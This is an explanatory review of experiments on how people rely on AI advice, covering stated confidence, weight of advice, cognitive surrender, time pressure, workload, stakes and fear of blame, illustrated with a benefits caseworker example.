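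The two results are compatible because an observer may see a quick choice between two images as confident and a slow reply to a complicated question as careful. In either case, the caseworker should not treat the speed of a recommendation as evidence that it is right.

### Percentages, labels and phrases

People respond to confidence in several formats. Sah and colleagues and Li and colleagues used percentages, while Fregosi and colleagues used short phrases for three levels of confidence, such as "the system is highly confident". Since the tasks also differed, these experiments can't show which format persuades people most.

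Fregosi and colleagues chose labels because people often find probabilities hard to interpret. They note that some studies have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. This inconsistency is also an argument against labels, because a reviewer who sees only "high" can't tell whether it means 75% or 95%.

The difference matters when the reviewer has a threshold. Suppose a system marks 100 recommendations to stop payments as "high", 60 with a calibrated score of 95% and 40 with a score of 80%. At the agency's nine-to-one ratio of harm, the caseworker's threshold is 90%.

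| What the caseworker does | Wrongly stopped | Wrongly continued | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything marked "high" | 11 | 0 | 99 |
| Overrides everything marked "high" | 0 | 89 | 89 |
| Sees the percentages and accepts only at 95% | 3 | 32 | 59 |

The label doesn't distinguish the recommendations she should accept from those she should override. With only the label, she can't reduce the harm below 89 units without examining the files herself.

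People may sort confidence percentages into rough bands. Fregosi and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people were more likely to trust an AI when its confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%. Someone who treats everything above 80% alike will make the same mistakes as someone who sees only the label "high".

The meaning of a percentage also depends on the number of possible answers. On a yes/no question, 50% is no better than a random guess, though it may sound like moderate confidence. On a puzzle with five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, so 50% indicates that the AI is doing better than guessing.

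Phrases can be informative if they match the model's internal confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues adjusted the wording of explanations to match it, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a phrase such as "I am fairly sure" has no fixed meaning unless the designer assigns it one. A calibrated percentage is the most useful format for the caseworker because she can compare it with her threshold. If nobody has checked its calibration, a percentage is no more reliable than a phrase, and its precision may be misleading.

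### When people pay little attention to the score

Stated confidence does not always have much influence. In the trivia tournament, 23 experienced players competed in nine teams. Each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AIs, and then gave a final answer. Gor and colleagues found that confidence did not strongly predict whether a team changed its answer. One of the researchers watched recordings of the teams' discussions and noted their reasons. The teams relied on agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions, on their own knowledge in 35.0%, and on confidence scores in only 2.2%.

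Ignoring the scores was probably wise. Decisions that relied on them were right 52.3% of the time, although this figure is based on few cases. The AIs came from different developers and their scores were not comparable. Once, an AI gave the wrong answer, "carbon", with 93% confidence, while another gave the right answer, "nitrogen", with 87%. The team had already worked out the right answer and kept it.

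The study doesn't rule out an effect of confidence. A player may be swayed by a score without mentioning it. The study also did not vary the scores experimentally, so it could not separate the effect of confidence from that of a good explanation.

The players also treated agreement as a sign of certainty, which could mislead them. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. Two systems built on the same language model may make the same mistakes.

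The teams had expert knowledge, a second AI for comparison and frequent chances to see whether the AIs were right. The caseworker may know her field equally well, but she has only one system and seldom learns the outcome. In those respects she is closer to the participants in the weight experiment who received no feedback. They moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

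## How AI advice shifts a reviewer's own estimate and certainty

AI advice can change a reviewer's answer and how sure she feels about it. Suppose the caseworker estimates from the bank records that a claimant has $2,000 of undeclared income, then sees that the AI's estimate is $6,000. She might raise her figure to $3,200, keep her $2,000 but feel less sure of it, or adopt the $6,000 and feel surer of it than she did of her own figure.

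A reviewer's estimate and certainty often shift separately. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten radiology residents rate how suspicious 223 breasts looked on mammograms. Four weeks later, the residents saw the same images with an AI's output and their own first ratings, and could revise them. They changed the rating in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. In 14.6% of readings they changed only their confidence, more often upwards than downwards in the sample as a whole. No group reread the images without the AI, so some of these changes may come from looking twice.

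### How far the answer moves

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to shift towards a value seen beforehand. If the caseworker sees the AI's estimate of $6,000 before she opens the file, she may start from that figure and adjust it downwards too little, especially if she is short of time. Researchers can measure this effect by showing different values to different groups. If people who first see $6,000 go on to estimate $4,600 on average, and people who first see $2,000 estimate $3,400, their estimates differ by $1,200, which is 30% of the $4,000 difference between the anchors. If the anchor is a random number, the whole shift is bias, but an AI's estimate usually contains some information, so part of the shift is justified.

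In a judge-advisor experiment, people revise a first estimate after seeing an adviser's. As a formula, the weight of advice is

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A caseworker who raises her estimate from $2,000 to $3,200 after seeing AI advice of $6,000 gives the advice a weight of 1,200/4,000, or 30%. The weight is zero if she ignores the advice and 100% if she adopts it. Because this method requires her to make an estimate first, her own figure may act as the anchor. She could therefore give the same advice too much weight if she sees it before making her estimate and too little if she sees it after.

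People typically move about a third of the way towards another person's advice, according to a 2006 review cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). But people moved much further in the weight-guessing experiments by Sah and colleagues, where the advisers had better photographs.

The figures for AI vary just as widely. Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, ran three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, described in HeadTopics' *ロンドン大学シティ研究：否定的感情を持つ人でもAI助言に影響*. Most participants said they preferred human advice, but AI advice moved their decisions about as much. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people switched to the AI's answer in about 29% of disagreements. In an experiment described below, people who chose to ask an AI followed it 80% to 93%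 of the time. Switching rates are not quite the same as weights of advice, because a person can't move partway from "no" to "yes". The people who chose to ask the AI may also not have had an answer of their own.

Whether a given weight is too high depends on how accurate the advice is. Let *σ<sub>s</sub>* be the typical size of the reviewer's own errors (their standard deviation) and *σ<sub>a</sub>* that of the AI's. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

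$$w^{*} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_a^2}$$

The table applies this to a caseworker whose own estimates have a typical error of $2,000.

| AI's typical error | Best weight | Her error at the best weight | Her error at 30% | Her error at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 80% | $894 | $1,432 | $894 |
| $2,000 | 50% | $1,414 | $1,523 | $1,649 |
| $4,000 | 20% | $1,789 | $1,844 | $3,225 |

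An 80% weight on the AI's estimate is best if its errors are half the size of hers, but too high if it is no more accurate than she is. Even then, it is better than ignoring the AI, which would leave her error at $2,000. The usual 30% is best only if the adviser's errors are about one and a half times as large as hers. If a better adviser's errors overlap with hers, the best weight on its advice is even higher, because her own estimate adds less.

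The table also shows that a reviewer who always moves 30% loses most when the advice is best. University of Milan-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* reports this pattern in research on advice-taking, where people fell furthest short of the best possible performance when they had the best advisers. This happened even when people knew how good they and the adviser were. One explanation the paper offers is that people accept an adviser knows more than they do on average, "but not in this particular case".

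### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who is unsure can sometimes put off the ruling, for instance by asking the claimant for more documents, but AI advice may make her less likely to do so. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose these questions because the model got almost all of them wrong.

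In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model each question. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later studies used wrong answers saved from it. Participants in Studies 1b, 2 and 3 saw one of these answers only if they asked for advice, while in Study 4 the advice appeared automatically. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

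| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

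(The percentages are shares of all questions, including those that people declined to answer.)

The wrong advice led people to give wrong answers both to questions they would otherwise have declined and to questions they would otherwise have got right. In Study 3, unpaid participants without AI gave 28 right answers and 40 wrong ones per 100 questions, and declined 32. Those with AI gave 11 right answers and 87 wrong ones, and declined 2. Of the 47 additional wrong answers, 30 correspond to the drop in declined questions and 17 to the drop in right answers.

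Participants with AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, people who worked without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 28% of questions right, while people with AI averaged 75.9 and got only 10% right. The ratings were not defined as probabilities, so this comparison between confidence and accuracy is rough. With payment, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

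Payment made people more careful with the AI. They asked for its advice on 4.9 of the six questions when paid and 5.4 when unpaid in Study 2, and on 4.5 and 5.3 in Study 3. In all three studies with payment, people with AI gave more right answers when they were paid. They also declined to answer more often in Studies 3 and 4, where a reminder of the payment rule accompanied each question. But they still declined far less often than people without AI, and this cost them money. At the rates in Study 3, people lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions with AI and 3 cents without it.

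In all three studies, access to AI did not measurably weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, although the researchers had predicted it would. Payment and AI seem to have affected that willingness largely independently.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the results can't reflect sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but whether it is sensible to follow advice depends on what people know when they receive it. These participants had no reason to expect an AI that was wrong on nearly every question, and little chance of finding out in six questions. Newer models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest question right. If participants expected the AI to be right about three times in four, they were right to answer, and a confidence of 76 was reasonable.

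The experiments still show that having an answer available causes people to decline to answer less often, because the researchers assigned access to AI at random. If caseworkers refer fewer cases after their agency introduces an AI system, the agency therefore can't conclude that they know more. The effect of payment also suggests that some participants ignored doubts when nothing was at stake. Participants consulted the AI less when they were paid for accuracy, but people who considered it their best source should have consulted it more. They may have looked up answers elsewhere instead, which the researchers did not record.

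The experiments do not show what happens when the AI is usually right. People would probably still decline to answer less often, but most of the extra answers would be correct. Capraro told IBM Think, a company publication, that the participants' behaviour looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether". Whether that is a mistake depends on how good the adviser is, as it does with the weight of advice.

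### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an AI that was only sometimes right, so their study can show whether people distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from deliberately handing over a limited task, such as arithmetic to a calculator. Cognitive surrender resembles what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, but also covers cases in which the AI is right.

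The three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven reasoning puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. Those with access consulted it on just over half the puzzles.

| | Share of puzzles solved |
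|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 45.8% |
| With it, when its answer was right | 71.0% |
| With it, when its answer was wrong | 31.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a *d′* of about 0.62 and a *c* of about −1.14, so people had some ability to spot wrong answers but accepted most of them.

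Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. If the chatbot was right half the time, people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, 5 or 6 percentage points more than those without it. Confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy, so overconfidence grew. People who received more wrong answers did not report significantly lower confidence.

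In another experiment, with 450 people, one group received money for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The other group received neither. The group with payment and feedback rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. Their *d′* was about 1.2, compared with 0.3, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. This was probably in part because they worked harder on the puzzles. The experiment didn't test payment and feedback separately, so their effects can't be separated. Even the group with both solved only 46% of puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% on a puzzle without it.

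The experiments recorded people's answers, so they do not directly show the state of mind that "surrender" describes. Someone who has tried a puzzle, failed and then asked for help may think hard about a wrong answer before following it. Shaw, quoted in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, says that the term does not imply that using AI is irrational, and that structured puzzles do not give a complete picture of how people use it.

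### Losing confidence after rejecting advice

AI advice can also make people less confident. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld. Participants talked briefly with another person and then decided how much money to give that person. They predicted how much the other person had given them and rated their confidence in the prediction. Each participant then saw an estimate presented as an AI's, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's own, and made a final prediction.

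Participants were less confident after seeing the advice, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. A person could therefore keep her answer but become less sure of it. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the drop may have come from being asked to think again. People who rejected the advice may also have differed in ways that affected their confidence.

A drop in confidence after disagreement is often reasonable. In the earlier example, an independent 70% view for the opposite answer reduced a 90% probability to 79%. Likewise, if the caseworker is 90% sure and a calibrated AI independently gives the opposite answer 70%, she should keep her answer but be less sure of it. If the AI's estimate is worthless, she should stay at 90%. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had no way to know that the estimate was not based on an analysis of their conversation.

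Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 adults became more confident in their choices when a chatbot agreed with them, but not significantly less confident when it disagreed. They were choosing how to resolve a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. These dilemmas had no right answer, which may have made the chatbot's objections easier to dismiss.

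Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and let them request a plan from an AI. People who declined to see the AI's plan became more confident in themselves, but unlike people who see advice and reject it, they had not seen a conflicting answer. In a second study of 300 people, the researchers chose at random who received the AI's plan, and receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan, and people who chose to obtain or rely on the advice often didn't notice.

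The direction of the change may depend on whether the person already has an answer. Many of the film participants had no answer until the AI gave them one, while Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had already chosen an answer and the AI gave them a reason to doubt it. No experiment has compared the two situations directly, and the tasks differed in other ways.

### Why certainty after seeing the AI is not a second opinion

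Suppose the caseworker opens a file with no view of her own, sees the AI's "95%", skims the bank records and now feels 95% sure too. If her certainty comes from the AI, the probability is still 95%, and treating her view as a second opinion would be the double counting described earlier.

A reviewer's agreement is useful only to the extent that she would have disagreed if the AI had been wrong. The table shows how likely a recommendation with a calibrated score of 95% is to be right when she agrees with it. The first row assumes that she is right 80% of the time on yes/no cases and that her errors are independent of the AI's. The second row uses the rates at which people followed the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

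| How she comes to agree | Agrees when the AI is right | Agrees when the AI is wrong | Chance the AI is right, given her agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| She judges the case without seeing the AI's answer | 80% | 20% | 98.7% |
| She sees the answer and follows it as often as the puzzle solvers did | 92.7% | 79.8% | 95.7% |
| She accepts every answer | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |

Her agreement cuts the chance of an error from 5% to 1.3% in the first case, but only to 4.3% in the second. She may feel just as sure in both, so she can't tell from her certainty which case she is in. Shaw and Nave measured people's confidence on each puzzle and found that it was not measurably higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Confidence was still somewhat informative, because people were more often right when they felt surer.

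People may also underestimate how much the AI has influenced them. In an earlier experiment mentioned by HeadTopics, advice from ChatGPT affected people's moral judgments, although 80% of them said it had not. A caseworker may therefore sincerely say she reached her own conclusion even though the AI's recommendation shaped what she looked for in the file.

The certainty a caseworker gets from the AI can then strengthen her trust in it. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) proposes that people use their own confidence to judge whether an adviser is reliable, particularly when they never learn the right answer. This works reasonably well if the person and the adviser make errors independently, since an adviser who agrees with what you are sure of is probably competent. The 2021 journal version reports that trust becomes distorted in predictable ways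 when their errors are correlated. If the AI's advice made the caseworker sure, she is judging the AI's reliability by its own advice.

The same problem arises when somebody else reads her ruling. A tribunal that finds "AI: 95%" and "caseworker: certain" in a file might count two opinions in favour of stopping the payments. It should count her opinion separately only if she recorded it before seeing the AI's answer or can point to evidence the AI did not have.

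## What time pressure, workload and high stakes do to reliance

The caseworker has five minutes for each file and dozens of files to get through, and the claimants' rent depends on her rulings. Time pressure, workload and stakes often rise together, but each can change her reliance on the AI in a different way.

### Less time for each case

In the pathology experiment described earlier, Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by having participants make half of their tumour-cell estimates, both alone and with the AI, against a 10-second countdown. Reliance on the AI, measured with a variant of the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Negative consultations occurred in 19 out of 280 estimates in each condition, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it.

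Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. Both parts are uncertain. Each condition had only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely, so the difference in severity could easily be due to chance. The experiment could also have missed a real 50% increase in frequency.

The rise in reliance is better supported, but it may have been sensible. When the pathologists worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. A person whose own estimates get worse should give more weight to advice that stays the same. If a pathologist and the AI were equally accurate without the countdown and made independent errors, the formula for the best weight gives 50% without it and 56% with it. That is about the size of the change Rosbach and colleagues observed. (Their measure also counts any change between the two rounds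 as reliance, even a change away from the AI's estimate, so it could rise simply because hurried estimates are less consistent.)

Relying more on an AI under time pressure can help or harm, depending on how reliable the AI is. In a simulated drone task, people who were short of time depended more on an automated aid. Their results improved when the aid was highly reliable and got worse when it was not.

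*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect on how often people accepted bad advice. Participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a set of rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, about half of them with an on-screen timer and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. Some saw the AI's advice with the question, while others answered first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer.

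| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad advice accepted** | | |
| Advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% |
| **Accuracy** | | |
| No AI | 66% | 51% |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% |
| **Seconds per alien** | | |
| No AI | 86 | 44 |
| Advice first | 76 | 41 |
| Own answer first | 79 | 55 |

("Bad advice" includes the inferior medicines, which earned half credit in the accuracy score.)

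People who saw the advice first accepted significantly more bad advice with the timers than without them, but their accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points, compared with 15 for people without AI. Some of the bad advice therefore probably replaced answers that hurried people would have got wrong anyway. Showing the advice first also raised accuracy more when time was short, by 23 points with the timers and 11 without them.

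In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. They accepted bad advice shown first 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap may have been small because people kept up their pace after the timers disappeared. If the same happens at the benefits agency, a rushed week could affect how caseworkers treat the AI's advice in the quieter week that follows, although the experiment covered only 20 minutes of work.

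These over-reliance rates don't show whether time pressure reduced people's sensitivity. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about managing uncrewed vehicles. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload, so time pressure can do more than make people more willing to accept advice.

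Whether a time limit creates pressure depends on how long the task takes. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. In laboratory studies without a time limit, people typically decide whether two faces match in 5 or 6 seconds. A border officer with a minute may therefore have enough time to compare the faces, unless checking documents and asking questions takes up most of it. Likewise, the caseworker's five minutes may be enough for a claimant with one bank account but far too little for one with six.

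Time limits also affect reliance on AI in longer tasks. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had 40 freelance developers build web applications in either one hour or four, using any AI tools they liked. The researchers estimated how many steps each developer would have needed without AI, then calculated the share of those steps that AI had saved. The average was 45% with one hour and 31% with four. The developers' ratings of their own mental load did not differ significantly between the two time limits, nor did the share of AI-written code they kept.

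Handing more work to the AI is a reasonable response to a short deadline, so this result doesn't show over-reliance. Padmakumar and colleagues also assumed that time pressure increases reliance when they used the deadline to validate their new measure, so the experiment is a weaker test of that assumption. But developers who handed over more work tended to understand their finished code less well, except those who used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task.

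### Sticking with whatever came first

Other experiments have found that people rely less on automation under time pressure, and Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey as evidence of this. But a later paper by the same two researchers, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2022), reports that people searched less when time was short and followed the aid without checking it thoroughly.

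Anchoring may explain some of the disagreement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two experiments. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation only after people had given their own answer, and those with more time were more likely to switch to it. In both experiments, people short of time stayed closer to whichever answer came first. If anchoring is the cause, time pressure would increase reliance when the AI's advice comes first and reduce it when people answer first.

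The pathology experiment fits this account. The participants had judged the images alone two weeks earlier, but in the second round the AI's estimate appeared with the image, so it could anchor their judgment. The alien experiment fits less well, because people who answered first accepted slightly more bad advice under time pressure, whereas the account predicts they would accept less. That increase was small enough to be due to chance.

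The effect of a deadline on reliance may depend on which part of the work it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues note that Cao's team limited the time for forming a first answer separately from the time for reconsidering it. Less time to reconsider usually reduced reliance, while less time to form a first answer had no consistent effect. The timers in the alien experiment put pressure on both stages. Rushing the first answer gives people more reason to follow the AI, but rushing the revision gives them less chance to, so the two effects could roughly cancel out.

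Time pressure could also increase reliance because disagreeing takes longer. In *Automated decision aids*, people judged whether aircraft were on conflicting paths, with or without an aid. When they gave the right answer despite wrong advice, they took longer than on comparable cases without the aid. A deadline could therefore prevent correct overrides while leaving most acceptances unchanged. If the caseworker needs four minutes to accept a recommendation and seven to find that it is wrong, a five-minute limit will turn some of her overrides into acceptances, even if she trusts the AI no more than before.

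### Emergency clinicians

The participants in most of these experiments were not specialists, but Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 clinicians trained to treat serious injuries, using 12 simulated cases of injured children. The clinicians listened to a report that averaged about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide which emergency interventions the child needed. The analysis covered decisions about blood transfusions and brain surgery. In some cases the screen summarised the patient's information, and in others it also gave recommendations at the end of the report. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

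The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as without any AI support. The summary alone did not improve the odds significantly. But chance or differences between the cases may explain part of the gain. When clinicians chose their final answer before the report ended, they were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with only a summary, even though the two displays were identical up to that point.

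In 134 of the 408 decisions for which the system had a recommendation, clinicians answered and moved on before it appeared. Those who had already chosen an answer when it appeared seldom changed it. They switched after 15 of 66 correct recommendations when their answer was wrong, and after 2 of 31 incorrect ones when their answer was right.

This pattern is consistent with clinicians anchoring on their own answers, and here it led mainly to under-reliance. When clinicians had recommendations, they were right in 64% to 68% of decisions, depending on when they settled on an answer, while the recommendations were right 75% of the time. The experiment can't show how much of this was due to time pressure, because every clinician had a time limit. The limit also wasn't very tight, since they ran out of time before answering in only 8 of 816 decisions.

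### A heavy workload

A heavy workload can change how a person uses an AI even when no single case has a deadline. According to studies cited by Rosbach and colleagues, researchers have mainly linked automation bias to multitasking. But it also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because the AI's output is difficult to check.

Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, review a study in which over-reliance grew as people kept using an AI that recommended complete decisions. They had expected this in long, tiring sessions, but it also happened in short sessions spread over a longer period, so fatigue within a session can't be the whole explanation. People may have stopped engaging with the task, as Zhang and Reicherts suggest, or learned that the AI was usually right and reasonably checked it less.

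Difficult cases add to people's workload. In two studies that Zhang and Reicherts describe, people could often rely on the AI appropriately when decisions were easy but accepted much more wrong advice when decisions were hard. They note that people who don't understand a decision have little choice but to follow the recommendation. Following it can even be the best policy if the AI is more accurate than they are on hard cases and they can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

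Professional pilots interviewed by Zhang and colleagues worried that an AI could add to their workload when it was already high. They said they would not trust its recommendations blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every one. Checking an AI adds to a busy person's work, and it takes longest in complex situations, when there is least time for it.

A heavier workload can justify checking fewer recommendations if the reviewer chooses the right ones to check. Suppose the caseworker has 24 recommendations to stop payments and time to check 12. Half have a calibrated score of 92% and half have 98%. With the same costs and checking accuracy as in the earlier example, she prevents about 5.0 units of harm by checking the 12 files at 92%. If she instead checks the first 12 to arrive, and half of them are at each score, she prevents only about 3.0.

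### Alerts and permission requests

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings after receiving many that did not matter. It leads to under-reliance, because people ignore correct warnings along with false ones. But people can also ignore most alerts without being fatigued. If only 2% of a system's alerts reveal a real problem, and people can quickly recognise which ones do, they should dismiss the other 98%. Fatigue is a better explanation if someone responds to one kind of alert at the start of a shift but ignores the same kind after the hundredth alert.

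Permission requests can cause the opposite error, over-reliance. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or running commands, often ask the user to approve an action before they take it. A user who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may begin to approve them without reading, and so approve a harmful one.

You can't tell from an approval rate alone whether this has happened. In this invented example, two users each receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful.

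| | Harmless requests approved (of 980) | Harmful requests approved (of 20) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 970 | 2 | 97.2% |
| Inattentive user | 953 | 19 | 97.2% |

The careful user stops 18 of the 20 harmful actions and the inattentive one stops only one, but a developer who records only approvals would see no difference without also knowing which requests were harmful. A rising approval rate could mean that the agent has become safer or that the user has stopped reading. Very fast approvals are a stronger sign that the user isn't reading, though an experienced user can recognise a routine command at a glance.

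### Higher stakes

In the experiment with imaginary creatures described earlier, people facing higher stakes accepted more wrong advice from the AI, although Johnson had predicted that they would check it more carefully. The 24 participants in the low-stakes group diagnosed a mild disease and could earn a bonus of £1.50, which shrank if their accuracy fell below 75%. The 28 in the high-stakes group diagnosed a life-threatening disease and could earn £4.50, which shrank if their accuracy fell below 90%. With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over their diagnoses but were no more accurate.

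When a participant in the low-stakes group had the right first diagnosis and the AI was wrong, the odds of keeping the right answer were roughly three times as high for each standard deviation of extra time taken. In the high-stakes group, the estimated odds hardly changed with time. Johnson summarizes the result as people increasingly deferring to wrong advice as they took longer, but the paper's figures don't clearly show that. Participants also chose how long to take, so harder images could have affected both their speed and their answers.

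It is unclear how far this finding applies to work with serious consequences. The sample was small, a few pounds is a modest incentive, and both groups gave the task the highest median rating for importance. The groups also differed in the description of the disease, the size of the bonus and the accuracy they needed to keep it, so any of these could have caused the effect. Johnson's measure combines diseases the AI missed with diseases it wrongly reported. If missing a fatal disease is much worse than treating a healthy patient, accepting more of the AI's warnings may be reasonable even though some are false.

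By contrast, people were more careful when money was at stake in the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues. The experimental setups may explain the difference. Shaw and Nave's paid participants also received feedback, which could show them when the chatbot had been wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues' participants could decline to answer. Johnson's participants had to diagnose every image, and their bonus depended on their overall accuracy. Higher stakes may make people try harder, but that helps little if they can't find out where the AI is wrong.

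### Fear of blame

High stakes can also make reviewers worry about the consequences for themselves if they are wrong. Some of the clinicians in the trauma experiment feared that ignoring an AI's recommendation could make their team distrust them or have legal consequences. A surgical resident thought junior doctors might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says". These concerns were about real practice, and the experiment did not test whether they affect decisions. In the simulation, where overriding the AI carried no legal risk, 12 of the 35 participants said they had ignored its recommendations.

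Fear of blame can cause over-reliance even in someone who judges the AI's accuracy correctly. Under the agency's standard, the caseworker should accept a recommendation to stop payments only if she is at least 90% sure it is right. Suppose she expects four times as much blame for wrongly overriding the AI as for wrongly accepting its advice, because if she accepts it she can point to the "95%" on the screen. If she minimises her own expected blame, her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and she will stop payments to some claimants she believes are probably entitled to them.

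In signal detection terms, blame has lowered her criterion for accepting a recommendation without changing her sensitivity. It may eventually reduce her sensitivity too, because she has little reason to study the bank records if she is going to accept the recommendation anyway. More accurate information about the AI would not solve this problem, since she already knows the recommendation is probably wrong.

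People can also shift blame to an AI. In an investment experiment described by Zhang and Reicherts, people who received complete recommendations tended to blame the AI when they were dissatisfied with the outcome. Johnson suggests that participants under higher stakes may have deferred to the AI because they could similarly share responsibility with it, but the experiment did not measure this.

Blame can also discourage people from accepting the AI's recommendations. If the agency holds the caseworker responsible for every wrongly stopped payment, whatever the AI recommended, she has a strong reason to check each recommendation to stop one. But if the agency never reviews payments she wrongly continued, she can protect herself by overriding all of those recommendations. The effect of accountability therefore depends on which mistakes the agency finds and whether it accepts following the AI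 as an excuse.

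## Changing when and how the AI's advice is shown

An agency that can't give its caseworkers more time can still change what the AI shows them. It can hide the AI's recommendation until the caseworker has formed her own view, add an explanation, or adjust or remove the "95%" confidence score. Like the warning in the earlier example, such a change may reduce over-reliance only by making caseworkers more suspicious, so it also matters whether they still follow the AI's advice when it is right.

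### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes the reviewer think before accepting advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 online participants. Each participant saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove. Some people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

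| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

(The last row is a calculation from the first two, since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.)

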